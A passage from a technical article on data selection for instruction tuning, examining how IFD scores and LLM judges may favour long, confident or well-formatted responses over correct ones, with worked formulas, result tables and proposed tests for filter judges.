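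RDS+ had the best average, and its lead over IFD grew with the size of the pool. When the methods chose 10,000 examples from 5.8 million, the average for RDS+ rose to 50.5 while IFD's fell to 35.8. However, RDS+, LESS and the embedding methods used examples of each task to guide their selection, and in the 10,000-example tests RDS+ chose a separate training set for each task. It is fairer to compare IFD with random selection, since neither uses any information about the tests.

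RDS+ also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process the whole pool. With that computation included, RDS+ used computing power more efficiently than balanced random selection only for training sets of about 326,000 examples or more.

### Why the selected data suit chat and harm short answers

Filtering without a judge thus produced a student model that a judge rated highly but that did badly at giving short, exact answers. The judge only evaluated the student, through AlpacaEval, and Ivison and colleagues used the original version of that benchmark, which doesn't correct for length. At least three explanations are possible, and all of them could be partly true.

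The clearest evidence is for a shift in task mix. A breakdown by source shows that IFD selected far more ShareGPT examples than their share of the pool would predict, while perplexity leaned towards FLAN. In Alpaca, Li and colleagues found that the most common requests in the top 5% were to write or generate a story, and the most common in the bottom 5% were to rewrite or edit a sentence. SQuAD-style examples are a near-ideal case of low scores because the passage contains the answer word for word, so a student model trained on the top of the ranking rarely gets them in training.

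Another result from Ivison and colleagues suggests that task mix can produce the pattern without a loss-based score. They used RDS+ to choose 939,000 examples from the data pool for TÜLU 3, a later model, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on them. When the targets were examples of all seven tasks, the model scored 80.2 on AlpacaEval and 90.2 on SQuAD. When the only targets were prompts from Arena Hard, a set of demanding chat requests, the selected data resembled chat, and the model scored 84.5 on AlpacaEval but only 66.3 on SQuAD.

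Response length is harder to separate from this, because chat requests usually get longer answers. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) compared IFD with choosing the longest responses, taking 5% of the GPT-4 version of Alpaca each time. Averaged over eight benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.94 with IFD, 46.82 with the longest responses and 42.99 with random selection. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 56.81, 56.88 and 49.70. IFD therefore had no visible advantage over counting tokens. This doesn't prove that IFD only measures length, because two methods can reach the same average with different examples.

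Length may also explain what went wrong on SQuAD. The test gives credit for overlap in words between the student's answer and the reference, and it penalises extra words. If the reference has two words and the student gives them inside a sentence of 20, its precision is 2/20 and its recall is 1, so its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 0.18.$$

A student that answered every question correctly in sentences like that would score 18 out of 100, close to the IFD student's 17.0. Ivison and colleagues had noticed in pilot runs that models often gave the right answer in too many words, so they put three worked examples in the prompt to prevent it. The IFD student may have given long answers anyway. If so, it lost some of its points on SQuAD for wordiness rather than for misunderstanding the passage, though a user who asked for a short answer would still have reason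 to complain.

The third possibility is that IFD selects mislabelled examples. A response that has little to do with its instruction scores close to 1, so a mismatched pair that scores 0.98 ranks near the top. Fu and colleagues point out that if the instruction raised the log-probability of every token by just 0.01, the perplexity version of the score would be 0.99, even though no token depended much on the instruction. The problem should be worst in large, messy pools, which would fit IFD's decline on the 5.8 million examples and its poor result in Deita's weaker pool. But nobody in these studies counted the errors among the selected examples, so the size of the effect is unknown.

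Separating the effects of task mix and length would take another experiment, in which a developer selected the top-scoring examples within each source and length band. If the student still did well on AlpacaEval and badly on SQuAD, neither task mix nor length could fully explain the results.

If a judge-filtered dataset is full of long, conversational answers, that alone does not show that the judge prefers them, since IFD, a ratio of two losses, can select much the same data. Loss-based and judge-based scores do seem to pick similar examples. In *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked WizardLM examples separately by IFD, by GPT-4o's rating of difficulty and by a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer), then compared the top 200 with the bottom 200 in each ranking. On all three scores, the high-scoring examples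 produced smaller gradients that were spread over many more directions. Length could also account for part of that, because an example with few tokens can only push a layer's weights in a few directions.

### Step length in reasoning data

Developers have since used likelihood-based scores to select reasoning data, where each response is a long worked solution. They usually keep the solutions with the lowest average loss under the student model, which is the opposite of selecting for high IFD. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* that this favours solutions with long steps.

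They had four models write five solutions each to 800 maths problems, then used each of four likelihood-based methods to select five of the 20 solutions to each problem. All four methods preferred solutions with more tokens per step. This is because the first token of each step is hard to predict, since the solution could go in many directions, and a longer step averages that token's high loss over more tokens. In one case, an eight-token step had an average loss of 2.15, while a 67-token step with a similar opening had an average loss of 0.41.

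Suppose the first token of every step has a loss of 6 and every other token has a loss of 0.3. A 600-token solution averages 0.87 if it is divided into 60 short steps and 0.40 if it is divided into 10 long ones. The version with long steps scores as far more natural, although the only difference is where the steps begin. Total length had a much weaker effect.

Wang and colleagues tried two corrections. The first leaves the first token of each step out of the average. The second keeps it, but fits a regression to estimate how much the proportion of first tokens changes the score, then subtracts that amount. On MATH500, a set of competition problems with fixed answers, Qwen3-4B scored 59.4% after training on the solutions with the highest uncorrected average log-probability, 77.8% with the first correction and 80.0% with the second. The uncorrected method also took most of its solutions from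 one of the four generators, while the corrected methods drew on all four more evenly, so part of the gain may come from variety.

IFD should suffer less from this problem, because it divides one loss by another and a step's first token raises both. Wang and colleagues did not test IFD, but their result clearly shows that layout can change a score that seems independent of taste. In their case, this lowered accuracy on problems with a right answer.

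### Revisions and current use

Fu and colleagues tried to fix two weaknesses in IFD. About 22% of the response tokens in the GPT-4 version of Alpaca are almost unaffected by the instruction, so the team computes the score only from the 50% or 75% of tokens that it affects most. The score is also unstable, and in one example it dropped sharply when "average" was replaced with "mean" in the instruction. The team therefore adds small random changes to each example 30 times, keeps the examples with high average scores, and from these chooses the ones whose scores vary least. The best version beat ordinary IFD by 0.8 points on both models, a small gain compared with the four to seven points that separate IFD from random selection.

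Two projects from September 2026 use IFD more cautiously, on pools with a single kind of task. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training data for the hardware language Verilog, discards examples that score 1 or more and leaves the rest of the selection to other criteria, so it doesn't favour examples just below the cut. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (Chay-intr, Harnchang and colleagues, 2026) starts with 17.85 million translation examples and keeps the top-scoring tenth below 1. It takes its practice examples from the middle of the perplexity range to avoid trivial and garbled text. Because the pool contains only translations, selecting high scores can't change the mix of tasks, although it may still favour loose or wrong translations. A larger model then rewrites the selected translations and checks them against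 explicit rules, which should catch some of the bad ones.

Selecting data from a general pool still weakens precise instruction-following. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* tested students on IFEval, whose prompts set requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or an output format. Students trained on data selected by IFD, Deita and three other methods improved on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the student trained on the full pool followed these requirements best.

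## Testing whether selection favours length

A filtered set can have longer responses than its pool because the judge favours length, because better answers happen to be longer, or because the filter changed the mix of tasks. Even a weak preference for length in the judge needs checking, since selection amplifies it.

### How a slight preference grows

Take the earlier model of a judge's score, quality $q$ plus a weighted feature of style, with length $\ell$ as the feature, a weight of 0.3 and a random error $\varepsilon$:

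$$s = q + 0.3\,\ell + \varepsilon,$$

where quality and length are standardised (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and all three are normal and independent. This judge cares mainly about quality, since it gives length less than a third of the weight.

If a filter keeps the top fraction $p$ of the pool, the average of any feature $f$ rises by

$$\Delta f = i(p)\times\operatorname{corr}(f,s), \qquad i(p)=\frac{\varphi(z_p)}{p}.$$

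Here $z_p$ is the cut-off that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$, and $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve at that point. The selection intensity $i(p)$ is the number of standard deviations by which the average score of the kept examples exceeds the pool's average. The correlation determines how much of that rise carries over to the feature.

The score's variance is $1 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 1.34$, so its standard deviation is 1.158. Its correlation with length is $0.3/1.158 = 0.259$, and its correlation with quality is $1/1.158 = 0.864$. Keeping the top 10% gives a selection intensity of 1.755, so average length rises by 0.45 standard deviations and average quality by 1.52. About 68% of the kept examples are longer than the pool's average, compared with 50% before filtering.

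| Share kept | Selection intensity | Rise in length | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.798 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 0.45 | 1.52 |
| 5% | 2.063 | 0.53 | 1.78 |
| 1% | 2.665 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

A stricter cut increases the gain in quality and the effect of the length preference in the same proportion. Both are more than three times as large when a developer keeps 1% of the pool instead of half.

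Length and quality are rarely independent. If their correlation is $r$, the score's correlation with length becomes $(0.3 + r)/\sqrt{1.34 + 0.6r}$. The next table compares this judge with one that gives length no weight, when each keeps the top 10%.

| Correlation of length and quality | Rise in length, no preference | Rise in length, weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.47 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
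| 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.10 |

When length and quality have a correlation of 0.5, an unbiased judge selects much longer examples than the biased judge does when they are unrelated. At a correlation of −0.3, the biased judge leaves average length unchanged, so its preference doesn't show. Comparing average lengths therefore can't establish a length preference or rule one out. The preference can even be harmless. At a correlation of 0.5, average quality rises by 1.58 with the preference and 1.57 without it, because length is then a sign of quality and using it partly offsets the judge's random error.

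### Training on the longest responses

If length is such a useful clue, a developer might not need the judge. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They compared this model with others trained on LIMA, on all of Alpaca, and on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had scored highest using the AlpaGasus method.

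On 1,030 prompts from five test sets, GPT-4 preferred the student trained on the longest responses to the LIMA student 46.3% of the time, and preferred the LIMA student 28.3% of the time. It also preferred the longest-response student to the other two students, and Google's PaLM-2 largely agreed. A student trained on the 9,000 longest responses also beat one trained on the original AlpaGasus set of about 9,000, so the result did not depend on cutting AlpaGasus down to 1,000 examples. With the larger Llama-2-13B, however, the longest-response student lost to the LIMA student.

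People compared the longest-response student with the one trained on all of Alpaca, using 100 of the prompts, with instructions to ignore length and an engaging tone. Of 425 preferences, 71.0% favoured the longest-response student. This is good evidence that the gain is more than a quirk of GPT-4, but people may not be able to ignore length even when asked to. Like the human study of AlpaGasus, this one had no random baseline.

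Zhao and colleagues included a random baseline in comparisons judged by PaLM-2, and they also graded the student models on MT-Bench. One of the three data pools was OpenHermes, which has about a million examples from several sources.

| Pool | Longest better than random (%) | Tie (%) | Longest worse (%) | MT-Bench, random | MT-Bench, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 72.1 | 18.0 | 9.9 | 3.74 | 3.96 |
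| WizardLM | 39.7 | 29.1 | 31.2 | 4.03 | 4.27 |
| OpenHermes | 84.3 | 10.4 | 5.3 | 4.06 | 4.18 |

On OpenHermes, PaLM-2 preferred the student trained on the longest responses in 84.3% of comparisons, but that student's MT-Bench score was only 0.12 points higher out of 10. A pairwise judge can pick the longer answer nearly every time even if the difference in quality is small, although the two evaluations also used different judges and prompts. Students trained on the 1,000 shortest responses did very poorly on both measures, scoring between 1.46 and 2.34 on MT-Bench.

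### Forcing the answers to equal length

Students trained on long responses write long answers, so Zhao and colleagues tried several ways to check whether the judges were only rewarding length. In one test, they prevented the student trained on all of Alpaca and the one trained on the AlpaGasus selection from ending an answer before the 150th token. This made their answers about as long as those of the student trained on the longest responses, but GPT-4 and PaLM-2 still clearly preferred that student's answers. The test shows that extra tokens alone aren't enough to win. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because a model that has to keep writing after finishing its answer will probably add filler.

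A more natural method is to ask the model for a different length, which did not work with Llama-2-7B but did with Mistral-7B. The full-Alpaca student averaged 197 tokens when asked to write a set number of paragraphs, against 184 for the longest-response student. In a second comparison, the longest-response student dropped to 158 tokens when asked to use as few words as possible, against 143 for an AlpaGasus student asked for more. The longest-response student won both comparisons under both judges. This is the strongest of the length tests because the longest-response student won the first comparison with slightly shorter answers.

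A third test raised the limit on answer length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The best Llama-2-7B student's answers became 38% longer on average, and its win rate on AlpacaEval changed from 7.88% to 7.83%. But a higher limit affects only answers that would have reached the old one, and many of those were probably rambling already. The result is therefore weak evidence about the difference between a short answer and a moderately long one.

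Responses of equal length can also differ in style. The researchers had ChatGPT criticise and rewrite the 1,000 longest responses, keeping the content but adjusting the detail and adding features such as bullet points. The student trained on the rewritten responses gave slightly shorter answers on AlpacaEval, but its win rate rose from 3.16% to 6.00%, so length does not explain the gain.

Tests with fixed answers support a more modest claim. Untuned Llama-2-7B averaged 53.1% on four such tests. Training on the longest responses or on the top 1,000 AlpaGasus examples raised this by about one point, while training on LIMA raised it to 55.9%. The student trained on the longest responses beat the LIMA student in GPT-4's comparisons but scored nearly two points lower on these tests. The student trained on the rewritten responses reached 56.4%, so a change the judge preferred did not reduce accuracy.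 Zhao and colleagues consider all this conclusive evidence that length bias does not explain their results. The evidence rules out length bias as the whole explanation, but how much it contributes remains unknown.

### What the AlpaGasus judge thought of the longest answers

The same experiments also provide evidence against the simplest account of judge-based selection, that the judge favours longer responses. Zhao and colleagues looked up the AlpaGasus scores of the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses and found that most had received 3.5, below both the pool's most common score of 4.0 and the cut-off of 4.5. Almost none of the longest responses were among the judge's top 1,000.

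Under the model at the start of this section, the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca, about 2% of the dataset, would average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean length. A judge that gave length a weight of 0.3 and kept 17.75% of the pool, the share AlpaGasus kept, would keep about 38% of them. Most of them actually scored a full point below the cutoff, so ChatGPT was clearly not choosing by length when asked to score accuracy one example at a time.

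That doesn't prove the judge had no length preference. The longest responses may contain more errors, which could have outweighed a small preference for length. The judge could also prefer a response of 100 words to one of 30 and still dislike one of 500. The students' answers fit a weak preference at most. On AlpacaEval, the Llama-2-7B student trained on the judge's top 1,000 wrote answers 27% longer than the full-Alpaca student did, but with Llama-2-13B they were 3% shorter. The students also had different training settings, so even the 27% may not come from the selection.

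Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model may prefer longer responses when it compares two answers but attend to other features when it scores a training example. If so, developers can't infer a filter judge's preferences from those of an evaluation judge, even when both are the same model. The prompt also matters, because asking for helpfulness or detail could make the judge favour longer responses more.

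### A second study and the question of detail

Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, independently reached much the same result. Shen argued from the superficial alignment hypothesis that selection should look for a human-like conversational style rather than quality or diversity, and selected long responses as a rough proxy for that style. Shen trained LLaMA-2-7B on selections from three pools and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models' responses, showing each pair in both orders. The "judge-selected" models were trained on data chosen using ChatGPT's scores, as in AlpaGasus.

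| Pool and number selected | Judge-selected vs random | Longest vs random | Longest vs judge-selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 1.10 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Alpaca, 9,000 | 1.16 | 1.36 | 1.29 |
| WizardLM, 4,200 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Dolly, 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| Dolly, 3,000 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.14 |

These are winning scores, so the longest responses won every comparison. Their advantage was smallest on WizardLM, where most responses are already fairly detailed.

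To find out why GPT-4 preferred the student trained on the longest responses, Shen read GPT-4's explanations for 50 of that student's 151 wins over the student trained on all of Alpaca on one test set. In 33 of the 50 pairs, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the winner for being more detailed. Shen agreed that the detail made those answers more helpful. In 4 pairs, the winning answer was worse, but GPT-4 preferred it for its detail. Shen calls this a false positive rate of 8% and concludes that the evaluation is reliable enough.

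The 33 pairs matter more than the 4 because they suggest that about two-thirds of the wins depended on detail beyond what the request needed. The full result on that test set was 151 wins, 36 ties and 65 losses, a winning score of 1.34. If two-thirds of the wins became ties, the score would fall to about 0.95. That is a rough lower estimate, because some of the losses may also have depended on detail and Shen sampled only wins. Still, the size of the gain depends heavily on whether the user wants the extra detail, and one person's reading of 50 pairs isn't enough to establish that.

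Shen then changed GPT-4's instructions, removing "level of details" from the criteria and telling it not to let length influence its verdict. The new verdicts agreed with the old ones 94.17% of the time. Shen takes this to show that the choice of prompt did not bias the result. But the verdicts would also agree if GPT-4 preferred longer answers under both prompts, so the test is weak evidence about whether it has that preference.

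### Gains that don't depend on a judge

Training on long responses also helped on tests with fixed answers, where a judge's taste can't affect the score. Shen's students averaged 49.90 across seven such tests when trained on the longest Alpaca responses, compared with 48.11 for the judge's selection and 47.90 for a random one. Nearly half of the two-point lead over random selection came from a single test, the reasoning tasks in BBH. Selecting by length had also done well against Deita, both in Deita's own tests and in those of Jia and colleagues.

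The benefit seems to shrink with stronger pretrained models. When Jia and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B, training on the longest 5% of Alpaca beat training on the full pool by 1.3 points, averaged over seven tests. On WizardLM and the GPT-4 version of Alpaca, the longest 5% did slightly worse than the full pool. Fu and colleagues found a large advantage over random selection with the same model, but their average includes two chat benchmarks graded by judges.

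A thousand long responses also give the student far more training tokens than a thousand random ones, so the usual comparison at equal numbers of examples favours them. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* held the total number of tokens fixed, and examples with a high ratio of response length to prompt length still came out best. But prompt tokens counted towards the total, so those examples still supplied more response text. The authors warn against using the ratio as a universal filter, because it could undervalue short answers that are correct and useful.

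*Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) tried to measure how much a response offers by counting the distinct features it activates inside a model. In Alpaca, the number of features had a correlation of 0.92 with text length. Some correlation is almost inevitable, since each extra sentence can activate new features. The longest responses weren't always the best training set in that study.

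### Telling padding from completeness

An answer can be long because it covers more or because it says the same thing in more words. A developer can test which of these a judge rewards by making two kinds of matched pairs. In a padding pair, the longer version adds words but no content. In a truncation pair, the shorter version is a good answer with its end cut off. A judge that scores only on length prefers the longer version in both kinds of pair, while a judge that scores on content prefers the complete answer but not the padded one. A judge that prefers neither the padded answer nor the complete one is ignoring completeness, which is also a fault in a filter.

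The simplest way to pad an answer is to repeat parts of it. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which Zheng and colleagues repeated items in lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the repetitive list more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%. *BabelJudge* (2026) pads answers by repeating sentences and truncates them by dropping their final sentences, so the same procedure works in many languages. Repetition adds no information, but it is easy to notice, so a judge that penalises it might still reward fluent elaboration.

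In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions and then expanded its answers without adding new facts, from an average of 64 words to 178. For 25 other pairs, Soumik cut comprehensive answers of about 485 words to roughly 40% of their length. Five judges compared the versions and could call a tie. In the table, the padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so 0 means no preference. The last column shows how often the judge preferred the complete answer to the truncated one under the plain prompt.

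| Judge | Padding, plain prompt | Padding, reasoning first | Padding, combined method | Complete answer preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100 |

All five judges recognised complete answers, but they differed on padding. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer version, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one. With 50 pairs, each padding score has a margin of error of up to 0.28, so Claude's preference for the shorter version could be chance. The pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of them the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these by actual length, so the answer counted as longer was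 the original rather than the padded one.

The two mitigations either barely changed the judges' preference for longer answers or strengthened it. One was a prompt telling the judge to reason step by step before its verdict. The combined method added a rubric with criteria such as completeness and reasoning depth, and ran each comparison in both orders. With five judges and two methods, the preference rose in eight of ten cases and fell in one. Yet the combined method raised agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer who chose a judge prompt by its agreement with people could end up with a stronger length preference. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

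### Results on natural answers

A much larger study seems to contradict these results. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, on MT-Bench and found that the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for every judge. For Llama 3.3-70B, which had the strongest preference for padding, it was 0.0011.

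The two studies measure different things. The MT-Bench answers come from real models and differ in quality as well as length, so a correlation of zero can hide a preference, just as average length did in the second table above. Zero is also surprisingly low, because if better answers tend to be longer, even an unbiased judge should choose the longer one more than half the time. Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one pairwise prompt and that their result does not show that the problem is solved.

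Comparing judges with people gives a better baseline for natural answers. Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually agreed with people when people preferred the longer answer, but much less often when people preferred the shorter one. A judge whose mistakes were random would be equally accurate in both cases. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses the same gap in accuracy to measure length bias in judges of answers about images.

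In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 11.3 percentage points more often than people did, and Llama 3.3-70B 9.9 points more often, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini chose it about 2 points less often. When people called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, with rates from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found a length preference in three of four judges. The preference is common but not universal, so a developer has to test the particular judge.

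### A test for a filter

Nearly all of these measurements come from pairwise comparisons, while a filter judge usually scores one example at a time. A developer should therefore run the padding and truncation tests by scoring each version separately, as the filter would. Tripathi and colleagues found that wordier or more assertive rewrites swayed separate scores less than pairwise comparisons, so separate scores may be less sensitive to padding.

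The padding test also gives an estimate of how much the preference will lengthen the selected set. If adding one standard deviation of length raises the score by $b$ on average, and the scores in the pool have a standard deviation of $\sigma_s$, the preference contributes about

$$i(p)\times\frac{b}{\sigma_s}$$

standard deviations of extra length. For example, if padding raises the score by 0.1 and the standard deviation of the scores is 0.5, a filter that keeps the top 10% adds about 0.35. The rest of any increase comes from other sources, such as a real link between length and quality.

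After filtering, the developer should compare the lengths of kept and rejected examples within each type of instruction, because a comparison over the whole pool can mislead if the filter favours some types over others. Suppose a pool has 500 factual questions with 20-token answers and 500 story requests with 300-token answers, and the filter keeps 50 of the questions and 150 of the stories. The kept examples average 230 tokens and the rejected ones about 143, although the filter ignored length within each type. This kind of shift is likely in real pools, since Shen found that "write", "generate", "create" and "compose" were the main verbs in 70% of the instructions with the longest Alpaca responses. Within each type, medians and quartiles are more useful than averages, which a few very long responses can distort.

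*MADS* (2026) makes such a check more precise by using a regression to test whether its selection method might just be picking long instructions. The regression used each example's length and the complexity score intended to guide selection to predict whether the example was selected. Both mattered, but complexity had 1.9 times the effect of length. The same regression works for a filter judge, with response length and instruction type as predictors.

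The last step is to train students on data selected only by length. The first student should get the longest responses in the pool, with the same number of examples and mix of instruction types as the judge's selection. If it does as well as the student trained on the judge's selection, including on tests with fixed answers, the judge is no better than selecting by token count. The second student should get random examples with the same mix of instruction types as the judge's selection and the same distribution of response lengths within each type. *MADS* built a similar random set, but matched it on instruction length. If the judge-selected student beats this second student, the judge is selecting for something besides length, though that could still be polished style rather than accuracy.

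## Testing whether selection favours confident tone and polish over correctness

An answer can sound more reliable without being more accurate. The writer can remove hedges, add figures, technical terms or citations, or use headings and bold key phrases. Any of these changes might raise a judge's score. A test of one of these features has to change that feature and keep the substance the same.

### Editing one feature at a time

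Zhou, Huang and colleagues (a different team from LIMA's) built JudgeBiasBench to test whether LLM judges favour features such as confident tone and polish over correctness (*Toward robust LLM-based judges*, 2026). They started with 500 pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one. For each style feature, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both responses, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. The assertiveness edit makes the worse response sound certain ("Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9"). Other edits add precise-looking numbers and complex terms, references to authorities, or attractive formatting. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the rewritten responses, and the team kept a pair only if the model still chose the response people had marked as better. This left between 304 and 380 pairs for each of these four features.

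The benchmark covers 12 biases in all. Besides these four, it varies length, flattery of the user and emotional tone. It also tests whether a judge follows a claimed majority opinion, favours the first response, treats the second response as a correction of the first, or reacts to the writer's stated gender or race.

The measure is the share of correct verdicts that the edit turns into wrong ones:

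$$\text{bias sensitivity rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts right before the edit and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts right before the edit}}.$$

The table gives this rate, in per cent, for seven prompted judges and one reward model.

| Judge | Assertive wording | Numbers and terms | Citations | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3 | 45.5 | 28.2 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 15.9 | 20.9 | 42.2 |
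| Qwen3-8B | 17.7 | 12.5 | 12.9 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| o4-mini | 10.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 13.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 22.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | 6.3 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 20.4 |

Every judge in the table except GPT-3.5 Turbo was most easily misled by formatting. The stronger models were seldom misled by false precision or citations. Small models tuned specifically for judging did much worse, and Prometheus-7B reversed 68% of its correct verdicts when the wrong answer sounded assertive. A judge's accuracy on unedited pairs doesn't show how easily it is misled. Two reward models were right on about 83% of those pairs, but across all the biases that apply to reward models, one reversed 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other 23.3%.

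The lowest rates may be little more than noise, because judges sometimes change their verdicts when they see the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each prompt twice to five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. On real user questions, the models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts. JudgeBiasBench doesn't subtract this inconsistency from its rates. It could also understate some biases, because its filtering step removed every pair that misled Gemini 2.5 Pro.

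### Judges that penalise a feature

JudgeBiasBench always puts the feature being tested in the worse response. A judge that penalises citations would therefore look robust, even though it would mark down correct answers that cite their sources. Lukassen and colleagues avoided this problem by adding citations to the better response in some prompts and to the worse one in others. GPT-4 Turbo generated the fake citations, each of which was a book, a web address or a quotation.

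The test covered the five 2026 models, two older ones and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The median typed model was right 66% of the time without citations, 81% when the worse response had one and 41% when the better response did, so it was penalising the citation. The 2026 language models showed a similar bias. This bias may be reasonable, because some of the citations were absurd, such as one that had Nelson Mandela commenting on birds leaving the nest.

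An emotional tone had an even larger effect. Rewriting the better response to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful lowered a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 language models had the same bias. However, the rewrites could also have made the answers less clear, and in this test the better response was the clearer one.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* studied real citations in 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Researchers had compared the answers with access to the sources, and four language models then judged the same pairs without the sources. A regression estimated how each property of the citations affected which answer was chosen, controlling for the length of the answers and how much content was unique to each.

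People slightly preferred answers that cited a wider variety of sources. An increase of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the judges. For a given variety, more citations lowered the chance by 3.5 points with people, 12.8 with Skywork-Critic and 2.1 with Llama, and had no significant effect with Gemma or Qwen. So these judges didn't simply reward longer reference lists, but they favoured variety more strongly than people did, although they could not check whether any source supported the claim.

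### Training a judge to resist

The JudgeBiasBench team also tried to remove the biases by training. GPT-4o wrote extra wrong responses that displayed the features prominently, then checked them and discarded the 11.9% that were no longer clearly worse. The researchers tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a small set of worked judgments, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for choosing the right response. They trained a control judge the same way, but without the extra responses.

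| Judge | Accuracy before the edits (%) | Accuracy after the edits (%) | Bias sensitivity rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| Trained without the extra responses | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Trained with the extra responses | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |

The judge trained with the extra responses scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than the control on four general tests of judging. Zhou and colleagues interpret these results as a gain in robustness with little loss in general judging performance.

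The second column suggests a less reassuring explanation, which is that the judge may have learned to treat a confident tone or tidy layout as a sign of error. A judge that ignored style would be about equally accurate before and after the edits, but this one was five points more accurate after them. In its training data, the extra responses with conspicuous style were always wrong, as they are in the edited test pairs. Used as a filter, the judge might therefore discard correct answers because they are well presented. Repeating the test with the style features on the better responses would show whether it has learned this.

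### How judges treat hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) looked separately at hedges such as "I'm not sure" and expressions of certainty such as "I am confident that". GPT-4o inserted them into correct and incorrect answers to factual questions, and human annotators checked the results. Five LLM judges then marked each answer right or wrong using a reference answer, so tone should have made no difference.

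The judges mostly accepted plain answers more often than emphatic ones, and emphatic ones more often than hedged ones. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more of GPT-4's correct answers when they were hedged. Human judges were about 87% accurate whichever wording they saw. Judges that seem to favour confidence may therefore be penalising doubt rather than rewarding confidence. JudgeBiasBench can't distinguish the two, because its edit makes one response more assertive and the other less so.

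A judge's preference for unhedged answers can reverse its ranking of two models. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 58.6% of cases. With hedges added to GPT-4o's answers, the share fell to 22.8%.

Later studies found the same preference in other settings. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored answers to job interview questions. All the models tested favoured confident answers, which averaged 3.276, over hedged ones, which averaged 2.610.

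*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, which score each response separately, as a filter does. It compared the wording "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. On multiple-choice maths questions, all five scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 25% to 47% of the time. These answers were very short, so the hedge made up much of the text. The penalty might be smaller for a full paragraph with one cautious sentence.

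Fein and colleagues largely removed the penalty. They found the direction in a model's internal activations that separates hedged from plain answers, and subtracted it before the model computed its score. The penalty fell to under two points for every model, while average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. Much of the preference therefore seems like it can be separated from the models' ability to recognise good answers.

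### What tone is worth against correctness

A 2 × 2 table shows how strongly a judge weighs tone. The one below gives the percentages of GPT-4's answers that Llama-3-8B accepted in the 2024 study.

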